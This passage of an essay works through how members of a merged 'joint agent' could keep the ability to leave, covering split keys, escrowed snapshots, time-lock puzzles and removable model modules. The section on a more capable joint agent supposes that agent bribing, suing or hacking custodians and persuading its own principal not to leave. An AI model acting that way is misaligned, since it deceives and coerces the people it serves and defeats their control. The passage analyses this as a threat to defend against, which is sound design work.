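Even experts choose to require every share of a split key, although losing one share then makes the key unusable. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three parts to decrypt the result. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and the association had to annul the vote, as Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had worried more about two trustees colluding than about locking itself out. It now plans to require only two of the three parts. If each trustee fails 5 percent of the time, this cuts the risk of losing the key from about 14 percent to 0.7 percent.

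These figures depend on custodians failing independently. A 1 percent chance that something disables all five at once, such as a fault at a cloud company they all use, would raise the risk for a 3-of-5 scheme from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Adding custodians who use the same company won't reduce this shared risk.

If each custodian has a 5 percent chance of failing each year and nobody replaces those that fail, the risk of losing the key reaches about 8 percent after five years. If the members restore a full set of five every year, the risk over the same period is about 0.6 percent. Shamir pointed out that one can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term. Old and new shares can't be combined, so a thief who steals two shares this year and one next year can't recover the key, provided the custodians have renewed the shares in between.

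Who appoints the custodians can matter more than any of these probabilities. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each choose one custodian and agree on two neutral ones. If release takes four of the five shares, the custodians Ana and Ben chose can block Chloe by themselves. If it takes three, they can block her only if a neutral custodian joins them. Even with Ben's help, Ana would also need a neutral custodian to read Chloe's snapshot.

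Chloe can prevent the second problem by encrypting the snapshot with a key of her own before the program encrypts it again. Then even five corrupt custodians can't read it without her key. She would lose her exit if she lost that key, but she can divide it among friends in the same way. The only remaining leak is an early release to Chloe, which would hurt Ana and Ben. She therefore has reason to prefer a lower threshold than they do, and 3 of 5 looks like a reasonable compromise.

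### Checking the shares without seeing them

So far, everyone has trusted the program to hand out correct shares. If it gave one custodian a wrong number, through a bug or on purpose, the error might go unnoticed until Chloe tried to leave. Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check their share when they receive it.

In the example, the program disguises the parabola's three coefficients by raising 2 to the power of each, dividing by 47 and publishing the remainder. For 7, 3 and 2, the published numbers are 34, 8 and 4. Custodian 1's share should be the sum of the coefficients, 7 + 3 + 2 = 12. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the product of the published numbers should leave the same remainder as $2^{12}$ when divided by 47. The product is 34 × 8 × 4 = 1,088 and $2^{12}$ is 4,096, and both leave a remainder of 7. If the program had sent 13 instead, the custodian would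 have got a remainder of 14 and complained. Anyone could find the secret from these published values by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

Chloe can run the same check at release. If a custodian under pressure sends her a false share, she can see at once that it is false and use another.

Ana may also want proof that each custodian got the right share, even though she sees only encrypted messages. Verifiable encryption provides this. The program picks a random number, say 5, and adds it to custodian 1's share, 12, to get 17. It encrypts the 5 and the 17 for the custodian in separate messages and publishes $2^5 = 32$. Ana picks one of the two messages, and the program must open it. If she sees the 5, she checks it against the published 32. If she sees the 17, she checks that $2^{17}$ leaves the same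 remainder as 32 × 7. She learns nothing about the share from either number alone, but the custodian can read both and subtract. If the program had encrypted a false share, at least one message would be bad, so Ana would catch it at least half the time. After 40 rounds with fresh random numbers, its chance of avoiding detection is less than one in a trillion.

These proofs show only that the custodians hold the right key. They would work equally well if the encrypted file contained random noise. As with the hash, only a trial run can show that the snapshot is a working agent.

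### How often software deposits turn out to work

Software escrow is the closest thing to a track record for escrowed snapshots, and the commonly quoted figures are bad. They come from Iron Mountain, which both stored deposits and sold tests of them. Its undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* states that over 76 percent of the deposits the company analysed were incomplete, 92 percent needed further input from the developer before anyone could build a running program from them, and 38 percent had no build instructions. In SCL's *Shoring-up Escrow* (2009), the solicitor Renzo Marchini quoted the company's 2007 figures, in which 97.4 percent of deposits were incomplete and 74 percent needed the developer's input.

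Iron Mountain had an interest in making untested deposits look unreliable. The figures also cover only deposits that somebody sent in for analysis, which may not be typical, and "incomplete" could mean anything from a missing manual to missing code. No independent count seems to exist. The closest is an audit by ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names and requires the companies running domains such as .com to deposit their records with an escrow agent. Its findings included deposits with missing mandatory fields (ICANN, 2018). Deposits can therefore be defective even when a contract specifies their contents and an outsider checks them, but these deposits were tables of data, which are much simpler than software.

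Real releases don't provide much evidence either, because there are few of them. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, gave their rarity as one reason to doubt that customers need escrow. Releases may also come in clusters. Marchini reported that NCC Group, another escrow company, had released 220 percent more source code in early 2009 than in similar periods of 2008, as the financial crisis put software companies out of business. A bad year for joint agents could likewise bring many members to the same custodians at once.

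I would not apply the 76 or 92 percent directly to snapshots, because a snapshot of a whole virtual machine includes the installed programs, so nobody has to rebuild them from source code. But Chloe has less chance of getting help. A software customer can sometimes call the developer's former staff, while the joint agent may be the party that least wants her old agent running again. Marchini also warns that even complete, working code may be of little use to a customer that hired a supplier because it had no programmers of its own. Similarly, if Chloe has relied on the joint agent for years, she may no longer know anyone who can set up her old one.

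Iron Mountain offered four levels of testing, which can be adapted fairly easily to agents. The lowest is an inventory, which for an agent means checking that the weights, memory and instructions are all there. The second is building the program, which for an agent means starting it on a clean computer. The third compares the result with the version in use, so the members would give the restored agent and the original the same decisions to make. The highest is a full trial, perhaps with practice accounts. It makes sense to run all four tests before sealing the snapshot, while the original agent still exists for comparison and nobody has to ask the custodians for the key.

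### Who can open the escrow

Software contracts usually make release of the code depend on a particular event. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the supplier's insolvency and serious failure to maintain the software as examples. When the customer claims that the event has happened, the escrow agent tells the supplier. According to *The Ultimate Guide to Software and Source Code Escrow*, by the escrow company Codekeeper, the supplier then has a notice period to contest the claim. If it doesn't justify its objection in time, the agent releases the code.

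This works fairly well for insolvency, which is a matter of public record. Other conditions cause more trouble, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) found that release events are often the most contentious point in negotiating an escrow. Suppose that Chloe could have her agent back if the joint agent treated her unfairly. The custodians would have to judge the conduct of a system they may not understand, and the joint agent would probably submit the best arguments. Ana and Ben could also object to every claim, and Chloe might earn nothing while the custodians considered it. Because Chloe would have to win the dispute before she could leave, this guarantee fails the test of not needing other people's consent.

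Release on demand avoids the argument because the custodians check only that the request really comes from Chloe and that an agreed waiting period, perhaps a week, has passed. Ana and Ben will dislike this, since Chloe could threaten to leave whenever she wanted lower fees. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows and Trustee Powers* (2007) mentions a similar fear among suppliers, that customers will use the threat of release as leverage in disputes about maintenance. But an exit guarantee is supposed to give Chloe that kind of leverage. The others can fairly ask that she not run her own agent while staying in the merger, so the request that opens the escrow should also start her departure.

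Time-lock encryption needs no custodians at release. The lock's maker hides the key behind a long calculation that uses a number $N$, the product of two large primes. To open the lock, Chloe starts with 2, squares it, divides by $N$ and keeps the remainder, then does the same with that remainder, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Each step needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The maker knows the two primes and can use them to reach the final result by a shortcut.

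If the primes are 7 and 11, $N$ is 77, and ten squarings, starting from 2, give the remainder when $2^{1024}$ is divided by 77. The maker divides the exponent 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates the answer directly as $2^4 = 16$. Chloe has to do all ten squarings to get 16. In practice, she might need to do trillions.

The lock takes a fixed amount of computation, though, so how long it holds depends on the speed of the computer. If Chloe's machine does a million squarings a second, she needs a year for 31.5 trillion of them, while a machine ten times as fast needs about five weeks. In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a similar puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. A programmer, Bernard Fabrot, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Chloe can also secretly start the calculation on the day of the merger, so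 Ana and Ben have to assume that she will have her agent back as soon as her computer can finish it.

Another kind of time lock uses a group of servers that publish a new key at fixed intervals. Anyone can encrypt a file so that only the key for, say, 1 January opens it. The date is precise, but the servers' operators are custodians again. Enough of them could collude to open the file early, or stop publishing keys.

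| Release rule, with 3 of 5 shares | Who can force release | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | Chloe, or someone who successfully impersonates her | Any three custodians |
| Custodians' judgment | Any three custodians, if Chloe persuades them | Any three custodians; Ana and Ben can delay it |
| Time-lock puzzle | Anyone with the file and enough computing time | Nobody, once Chloe has the file |

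Release on demand seems to me the best main rule, because Chloe only needs to prove who she is. A time lock is a useful backup if the merger has a fixed term. If the members agree to review the merger after two years, they can set the lock to open around then, and Chloe gets her copy even if every custodian has disappeared. She should still encrypt the snapshot herself before it is locked, or Ana could run the calculation that opens the lock and read it.

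### The case against key escrow

Many security experts distrust anything called key escrow, with good reason. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a key held in escrow for the police. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, argued that such systems would be less secure and more expensive than encryption without escrow. Employees of the key holders could abuse their access or give in to blackmail. A collection of keys would be very valuable to thieves. Splitting each key in half would reduce these risks but at least double the key holders' costs. They also noted that people had found flaws in the Clipper system after its introduction, even though the National Security Agency had designed it.

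The government gave up on key escrow in 2000. When officials in the United States and Britain again asked for access to encrypted data, many of the same experts wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). By then they had examples of misuse. In Greece, unknown people had used the wiretapping function of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months. Insiders at Telecom Italia appeared to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people.

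They were answering officials such as James Comey, then FBI director, who had asked for a "front door" with court orders and clear legal rules, and had argued that engineers could handle the security risks better if they designed for access from the start. In 2018, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, argued that phone makers could protect keys for unlocking phones the same way they already protect the equally valuable keys they use to sign software updates. Critics answered that a company rarely uses its signing keys, whereas police would want phones unlocked every day, and frequent use makes a key harder to guard.

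Most of this argument is about features that Chloe's escrow doesn't need. The police wanted access to everybody's communications within two hours, at any time of day, without telling the owner. Chloe is the owner, wants only one stored file back, and can wait a week. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the demand for speed would make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, as security engineers normally would with such valuable keys. In 1997, the group had accepted that owners sometimes need to recover the keys to their own stored data, and named secret sharing as one way to do it.

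Some of the criticism does apply. Custodians have employees who can steal or take bribes. If a few popular custodians serve thousands of mergers, they will hold the sort of collection that attracts thieves, so it is safer for different mergers to use different custodians.

The most relevant warning from Abelson and colleagues is that someone who steals an official's signature key can use it to forge requests for other keys. A joint agent that manages Chloe's affairs may already have her signature key, her email account and recordings of her voice. It could request her shares in her name, or withdraw her request during the waiting period. The custodians should therefore accept a request or withdrawal only from Chloe in person, or by another means she has never given the joint agent.

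### Facing a more capable joint agent

Nobody has tested whether custodians can resist a joint agent that is much more capable than they are. It could offer them money, sue them, break into their computers or find arguments they can't answer. To stop Chloe leaving, it would only have to persuade three of them to wait a little longer.

Secret sharing helps less here than it appears to in the earlier table. Suppose the joint agent can talk any one custodian into refusing with probability 30 percent. Then it gets the three refusals it needs to block the release about 16 percent of the time, so the group is more reliable than a single custodian. But if it succeeds with each custodian 60 percent of the time, it blocks the release about 68 percent of the time, and the group is less reliable than a single custodian. If Chloe needed only two shares, the joint agent would have to persuade four custodians,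 and at the same 60 percent rate its chance of blocking the release would fall to about 34 percent. But Chloe could then also get her agent back early with the help of just two custodians, which Ana and Ben may not accept.

Even these figures hold only if the attempts are independent. An argument or a software flaw that works on one custodian may well work on all five, particularly if they use the same lawyers or take advice from the same AI model. It is better to choose custodians in different countries and lines of work, and to avoid any that do business with the joint agent.

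Members can also leave the custodians less to decide. If custodians only have to check that the request comes from Chloe and that a week has passed, there isn't much room to persuade them, and one who hesitates is plainly breaking the agreement. Custodians could keep their shares on paper in a safe, where hackers can't reach them, and refuse to discuss requests with the joint agent. A large penalty for refusing a valid request would make bribes more expensive. Software escrow is a poor model for this, since Mezrich counted the limited liability of escrow agents among its defects, and a custodian that risks only its annual fee has little reason to stand up to a rich opponent.

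None of this helps if the joint agent convinces Chloe that leaving would be a mistake. That may be easier than corrupting three strangers, because the agent talks to her every day and knows her finances and her worries. She could ask one of the custodians to meet her once a year, without the joint agent, to go through what she would gain and lose by leaving.

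## Joint models built from detachable modules

A snapshot in escrow becomes outdated as the joint agent keeps learning. Members can partly avoid this by building the joint agent from detachable modules. Each member contributes a module, a part of the neural network that they can keep improving during the merger and take with them when they leave. The rest of the network should still work without it.

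Researchers have already built language models like this, with up to 37 billion weights. They wanted to let organisations combine their knowledge without sharing their data, or to control which users get which abilities. They weren't designing exits for AI agents, so their experiments give much better evidence on some of Chloe's questions than on others.

### How a mixture of experts works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention updates each token using the tokens around it, so the model can treat "bank" differently near "river" than near "loan". The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. These networks seem to store much of the model's information about particular subjects.

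In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks side by side. The field calls them experts, and they are the modules here. A small component called the router has one row of numbers for every module. It multiplies each row by the numbers that represent the token and adds up the results to get a score. The highest-scoring modules process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together, giving more weight to higher scores:

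$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i\, M_i(x), \qquad \text{score}_i = r_i \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is the token, $M_i$ is a module, $r_i$ is its row in the router and $p_i$ is the weight computed from the module's score.

Suppose a token is (1, 2), and the rows are (1, 1) for a public module, (3, 1) for Ana's, (1, 0) for Ben's and (0, 3) for Chloe's. The scores are 3, 5, 1 and 6, so a layer that uses two modules per token uses Chloe's and Ana's. If Chloe leaves and the others delete her row, the remaining scores stay the same, and the layer uses Ana's module and the public one.

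That makes the architecture attractive to parties who may want to leave, but most developers use it to save computation. They train all the modules and the router together on all their data, so no module belongs to any one party.

### Training the modules apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) showed in *FLEXOLMO* how data owners can train their modules separately and still combine them. Every owner starts from the same public model, which the researchers trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner makes a version with two modules per layer, both copied from the public model. She freezes one, along with the attention and everything else the owners will share, and trains only the other on her own data.

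Each owner's module is trained alongside the same frozen module, so the owners' modules also work fairly well with each other, although no two of them have been trained together. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training, the merged model averaged 38.8 on their tests, barely better than the public model's 36.9.

The owner trains her router row at the same time. It starts as an average of numerical summaries of her documents, so text like hers gets a high score. To merge their modules, the owners put them side by side and stack the router rows. Each owner trained her row against only the public module's row, so Shi and colleagues subtract a little from every private module's score.

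To remove Chloe, the others delete her module and her row, with no further training. The removal is exact because the shared parts never changed while she trained on her data, so the remaining model is the one they would have had if she had never joined.

An optional last step weakens the guarantee. The owners can tune all the rows together on public texts selected to resemble their private data. This raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8, but it adjusts Ana's and Ben's rows while they compete with Chloe's, so her influence remains in their rows if she leaves. To remove it, they can go back to saved copies of the untuned rows or repeat the tuning without her. Tuning used 5 billion tokens in total, compared with the 50 billion each owner used to train a module.

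### What the group gains, and what it loses when someone goes

Shi and colleagues first combined four datasets (public web text, mathematics, code and educational text) and tested the models on 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier way of merging separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted model, equal training compute | 46.3 |
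| Unrestricted model, double the compute | 51.5 |

The unrestricted model is a mixture of experts trained on everybody's data at once. Training it takes about twice as much computation as training FlexOlmo on the same amount of data. When both were given equal computation, the unrestricted model saw only half as much data, and FlexOlmo beat it. When the unrestricted model saw all the data, it scored 14.6 points above the public model, while FlexOlmo scored 10.9 points above it, or about three quarters of that gain. So members who are short of computing power may lose nothing by keeping their modules separable, while members who have enough to train on everything give up perhaps a quarter of the gain. Nobody knows how these test scores would translate into income, such as the 5 units a year that Ana, Ben and Chloe gain by merging.

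Running the model also takes extra computation. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues added a mathematics module and a code module to a stronger public model. The combined model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for an ordinary model with the same amount of training, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation to run with all three modules active. Their largest version has eight modules and uses four per token, because performance on a general knowledge test stopped improving beyond four. The computation needed to run the model therefore doesn't have to rise with every new member, though the storage does.

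They also removed the news module from the eight-module version. The model got worse at writing news, but its results on other tasks hardly changed. For Ana and Ben, this means that one departure need not damage the whole model.

But news, mathematics and computer code are easy to tell apart. Ana, Ben and Chloe all manage money, so the router might not reliably match each token to the right module. Removing Chloe's module might then barely affect the others, because Ana's handles the same topics, or it might make the joint model slightly worse at everything. Nobody seems to have tested modules from owners in the same line of business.

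The more the other members would lose if one left, the more bargaining power she has. If Chloe has only a copy in escrow, Ana and Ben lose her capital and little else when she leaves. If she can also take her module out, they lose the knowledge in it too, so they have more reason to treat her well. But a module can give its owner too much bargaining power. In the test with four datasets, the public model scored 8.1 on mathematics and the merged model scored 50.7, so the owner of the mathematics module could have demanded a lot for staying. A group that depends heavily on one module would be wise to find a second source for it.

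### Copies and leaks

To merge, Chloe has to give the others her module's weights. Ana could delete the module while Chloe watches and install a copy the next day. With exact removal, the members can make a model without Chloe's contribution, but nothing forces them to use it. Preventing Ana from reinstalling the module would require a model that no participant can extract, which depends on splitting its keys.

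A copied module may also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation matched the original by at least 90 percent. The extraction rate was 0.1 percent for the public model, which had never seen the mathematics data, 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module, and 1.6 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

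The paper suggests that these rates are near the upper limit for its datasets, because the mathematics data was the smallest set and the model was trained on it three times. Even so, 0.7 percent of 10,000 documents is 70 documents, which is too many if they contain clients' names and account numbers. For private data, the paper recommends differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the weights.

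### Skills that don't stay inside a module

Freezing the shared parts works well when the modules mainly learn about a subject. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that it works less well when the modules have to learn new ways of behaving. They used a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) to add modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained as an assistant.

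With the shared parts frozen, the tool-use module scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool-use training. Calling a tool requires special tokens that the frozen parts had not learned to represent. When the researchers also trained the layers that read tokens in and write them out, the score rose to 46.4. For reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training reinforces the successful attempts, they had to unfreeze the attention layers as well.

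This matters for AI agents, which use tools constantly and learn much of their behaviour by reinforcement. Training their modules would probably also require changes to the shared parts, leaving each owner with a different version of those parts. BAR averages these versions, then freezes everything except the router and trains the router on 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples from all the owners.

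In BAR, unlike in basic FlexOlmo, the router needs retraining every time a member joins or leaves. The retraining is a small job, but the owners have to gather some of their examples in one place to do it.

The merged model scored 49.1 overall, up from 31.3 for the starting model. A single model retrained on everything scored 50.5, but this required access to the original developer's training pipeline. A less resource-intensive version of retraining reached 47.8. Members can also replace one module without disturbing the rest. A newer code module raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points.

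The saving grows with the size of the group. Suppose it costs 1 unit to train on one member's data, and ten members join one after another. If the group retrains on everyone's data each time, it pays 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. If it trains only the new member's module, it pays 10, plus the cost of the routers. (BAR's modules cost somewhat more than 1 unit each, because the owner trains hers alongside the anchor.)

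Replacing the common base model is much harder, because every owner then has to retrain her module. AI models improve so fast that a group would want a new base fairly often. A member who is slow to retrain could delay the whole group, and a member who leaves will have a module that fits only the base she trained it for.

Morrison and colleagues added their modules one at a time, so their results, read in reverse, suggest what would happen if a member left. Without the safety module, the model scored 46.5 overall and 74.9 on safety. Adding it raised those scores to 49.1 and 94.0 and barely changed the scores for mathematics, code and tool use. But the smaller model had never contained the safety module. To get the same result after a departure, the remaining members would have to average the shared parts again without the departing member's contribution and retrain the router.

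### Taking a member out of an average

Averaging again is easy if everybody has kept their own version of the shared parts. If they haven't, they may still be able to subtract the leaver's version, as Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, explain. Suppose one shared weight is 2 in Ana's version, 4 in Ben's and 9 in Chloe's. The average is 5. When Chloe leaves, the others calculate

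$$\frac{3 \times 5 - 9}{2} = 3,$$

which is the average of 2 and 4. They need only the old average and Chloe's version, and they do the same for every shared weight. Chloe can do the sum herself, so she can check any model that the others present as free of her contribution.

Fanì and Ersoy's method, DUME, makes the router subtractable too. Instead of training the router gradually, they calculate it from a formula. Each member passes some sample texts through the model. For every token, the program takes the vector $x$ that reaches the router and a label $y$ that shows whose text it came from, and adds their products to two running totals:

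$$A = \sum x^{\top}x, \qquad b = \sum x^{\top}y, \qquad W = (A + \lambda I)^{-1} b.$$

$W$ holds the router's rows before a final rescaling, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Since $A$ and $b$ are plain sums, the others can subtract Chloe's part and recalculate the router. The samples can be small: with 3-billion-parameter models, 20 texts per subject gave an average score of 95.0, and 820 gave 95.7, where 100 means that the merged model does as well in each subject as that subject's specialist model.

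In the deeper layers, the subtraction leaves Ana's and Ben's totals slightly out of date, because the vectors $x$ were computed by shared parts whose average still included Chloe's version. For an exact result, Ana and Ben have to run their samples through the new model, which takes little time.

The owners can avoid this problem altogether by freezing the shared parts, as in FlexOlmo. Fanì and Ersoy tested this in two settings where the models only had to predict text on a subject. The merged model scored 98.5 with frozen parts and 96.7 without in one setting, and 92.6 with and 92.7 without in the other. Freezing therefore seems to do little harm to performance when the models only need knowledge of a subject, whereas Morrison and colleagues found that it greatly reduced performance on tool use.

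Subtraction stops working once anyone trains the averaged weights further. Suppose one round of training moves the shared weight halfway towards 7, so that it goes from 5 to 6. Chloe then leaves, and the others subtract her 9:

$$\frac{3 \times 6 - 9}{2} = 4.5.$$

If Chloe had never joined, the weight would have started at 3, and the same training would have moved it to 5. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because the training began from a number that included her contribution. The mistake is easy to correct in this example because the rule is so simple, but in a real network the change in each weight depends on all the other weights and on the data at every step. The only sure way to remove Chloe's contribution is to go back to the average from before the training, subtract her version, and train again.

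Members who want exact removal should therefore either keep the untrained average and the data they used afterwards, or not train the shared parts after the merger. Skipping this training might not reduce performance much. When Fanì and Ersoy trained the router after merging, it brought no improvement in three of their four settings. In the fourth, with the largest models, it raised the score from 104.0 to 109.8. Only the router changed, so a group could use the trained router until someone leaves and then calculate a new one. The same should be possible in BAR, which also trains only the router after averaging.

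### When the shared part learns from everybody

A joint agent that works for years may need shared parts that keep learning. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a design with such parts in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, gives every layer a large core that is always active and a small module for each special subject. When the model trains on text about one of these subjects, the core and that subject's module process it together. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only with a probability that the designers choose. The core therefore learns a little about each special subject, so deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of its subject but not quite all.

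Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model trained on all the data needs to predict text as well as the tested model. A ratio of 0.8 means that the tested model is as good as the ordinary one at 80 percent of the ordinary model's training. They first trained small models, of about 26 million parameters, on children's stories and treated four story topics as removable.

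| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Never training on the removed topics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Training on everything, then unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

By this measure, GRAM's approximate removal was as good as never having trained on the topics. The ratio on removed topics was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a model that had never seen them. Both ratios are this high because a model that can write children's stories in general can write a passable one about aliens without having trained on that topic.

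The last column shows a tougher test. After Chloe leaves, Ana and Ben may still have a few of her documents, and if traces of her data remain in the core, a little retraining might bring the rest back. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic. GRAM recovered no more than the model trained without those topics. The third model, which was trained on everything and then put through an unlearning procedure, recovered almost completely. So the members can't train one joint model and count on removing Chloe's contribution later. They have to separate it during training.

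Designers can choose how strict the separation is. When Roland and colleagues never let the special topics change the core, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones. When they always let the special topics change it, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. Stricter separation makes the model worse for everyone as long as nobody leaves. Even at the strictest setting, the removal was not exact, because the core did some of its ordinary training with a module switched on.

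Some of that joint training helped the core work with a module, but too much made it depend on having one. When the core always trained with a module active, its ratio on general stories fell to 0.79 with all the modules removed. When it never trained with one, the ratio was 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. A mixture of the two gave about 0.93 either way. A group that wants to survive members' departures should therefore train its model both with and without each member's module from the start.

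Larger models gave similar results. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As the models grew, removal became more thorough, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of models never trained on the removed subject. However, they trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and the 5-billion model's score on the subject it kept was inconsistent with the rest. They also don't know how the later training that turns such a model into an assistant would affect it. Morrison and colleagues had trouble with frozen parts at that stage.

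In everyday use, a joint agent's experience won't be neatly labelled by owner, so it matters how GRAM performs when labels are missing. With half of them missing, its ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, while a model that avoided only the labelled examples reached 0.85. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology texts also mainly change that module. I doubt this would help Ana, Ben and Chloe. If all three trade the same shares, nothing in an unlabelled trading record shows whose module it should change.

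### Switching a module off

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM for access control. With one model, a developer could switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. Training a separate model for each of five such combinations would take five times as much computation. Shi and colleagues mention a similar use in coding assistants that must follow each engineer's access permissions. Roland and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Ghosal and others that uses masks to remove individual facts instead of whole subjects.

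A permission system like this would be useful while the merger lasts. Chloe could let her module work on the joint portfolio but not on Ana's private business, and the members could switch it off for an afternoon to see how much they rely on it. But switching a module off doesn't remove it. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module's influence up from nothing to full strength, the ability returned to its normal level. If Chloe left, she would have to trust whoever controls the switch to keep her module off, which is no better than needing their consent to leave.

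### What the leaver takes with her

Researchers have mostly measured how removing a module affects the rest of the model. Chloe also wants to know what she could do with her module on her own.

She can't run her module by itself, because it contains only one piece of each layer and does nothing without the attention and the rest of the model. This is a small problem in FlexOlmo, because the base model is public and she can rebuild the two-module version she originally trained. Shi and colleagues leave this version out of their main comparisons. The single-subject models they include are ordinary models trained further on one dataset, and some lost much of their earlier ability. The code model averaged 27.5, well below the public model.

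Morrison and colleagues provide the closest thing to a measurement, since they tested each module with only the anchor beside it.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics module alone | 39.3 | 55.8 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 75.4 |
| Code module alone | 38.8 | 26.9 | 50.4 | 19.8 | 75.3 |
| Tool-use module alone | 37.2 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 46.4 | 79.1 |
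| Safety module alone | 35.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 21.1 | 94.6 |
| All modules merged | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each owner would keep nearly all of her own speciality and lose most of what the others contributed, which is roughly what an exit should do.

These figures depend on how the owners trained their modules. Morrison and colleagues mixed general examples with the specialized ones. With this mixture, the mathematics module's overall score after fine-tuning was 36.8. When they fine-tuned it on mathematics alone, its score at that stage was 25.8, which is worse than the starting model. A member who expects the others to supply all the general skills might train a narrow module like that and regret it when she leaves.

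The figures also describe modules before the merger. If Chloe cut her module out of a joint model after two years, the shared parts she took with it would be an average of everybody's, and nobody has measured how well her module would work with them. She should keep the two-module version each time she retrains. That version is also a snapshot, so the other members may want it in escrow for the same reasons as before.

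In DUME, the members bring complete models to the merger, so a member who leaves can go back to her own, but the value of this fallback varies a lot. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the merged model averaged 96.8 across four subjects. The mathematics specialist alone averaged 82.8, and the multilingual specialist only 52.3, largely because it did very badly at mathematics. The other members would know that the owner of the multilingual model had much more to lose by leaving than the owner of the mathematics model.

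GRAM is the least favourable design for someone who leaves. In the 800-million-parameter models, each module has only 49 million parameters and relies on the core for everything general. Making the modules self-sufficient doesn't solve this. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design with equal-sized modules and no always-active core, and its ratio on the topics it was supposed to keep was 0.18. A module with little data can't learn basic language from that data. So Chloe would need a copy of the core, but the core has also learned from Ana's and Ben's data, and they may not want her to take it.

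### Why a module is not an agent

Even with a working module and a base model to put it in, a leaver recovers only her old agent's knowledge and skills. The agent also had goals, memories, instructions and unfinished tasks, and none of these experiments tried to put them into a module and then remove them.

There is a little evidence that behaviour can be modular. Adding the safety module in BAR changed how the whole model responded to harmful requests. But the other modules also scored much higher on safety than the starting model, although nobody had trained them specifically for it. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics module on mathematics alone, its safety score was 43.2, and mixing in general examples raised it to 72.7. Deleting the safety module would not remove a habit that the other modules have also learned. Chloe's refusal to buy tobacco shares could spread through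 the joint model in the same way. So could a preference of Ana's that Chloe doesn't share, and Chloe might then take it with her when she leaves.

The router chooses modules separately for every token in every layer, so the same token may go through Chloe's module in one layer and Ana's in the next. The joint model never produces a separate judgment from Chloe's module that somebody could compare with the final decision. If the model sells Chloe's shares at a bad price, nobody can say whose module was responsible.

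With present methods, members would do better to keep their goals outside the network, in instructions and memory files that each of them owns, and to use the modules only for knowledge and skills. A member who left could then combine her module with her own files and a base model. This arrangement is close to keeping whole agents separate, which would avoid the need to split a network.

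## Joint agents built as federations of separate agents

A federation is a joint agent made of separate agents that keep their own state and cooperate through a defined interface. This is the loosest form of merger, and if Chloe left, she would keep the agent she already has. The main difficulty is ensuring that her agent can still work without the others after years of close cooperation.

Simple versions of these federations already exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the payments network Swift ran a trial in 2025 in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. *Cortex-FL* (2026) describes a system in which separately owned agents arrange to train a model together. Each owner keeps her raw data to herself, and her agent needs her permission to join a project or pay for anything.

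### The parts of a federation

Each member's agent has its own memory, credentials and instructions. Chloe's agent has been told that she won't buy tobacco shares, holds the password to her brokerage account and keeps its notes on a computer she controls. Ana's agent can ask it questions but can't read the notes.

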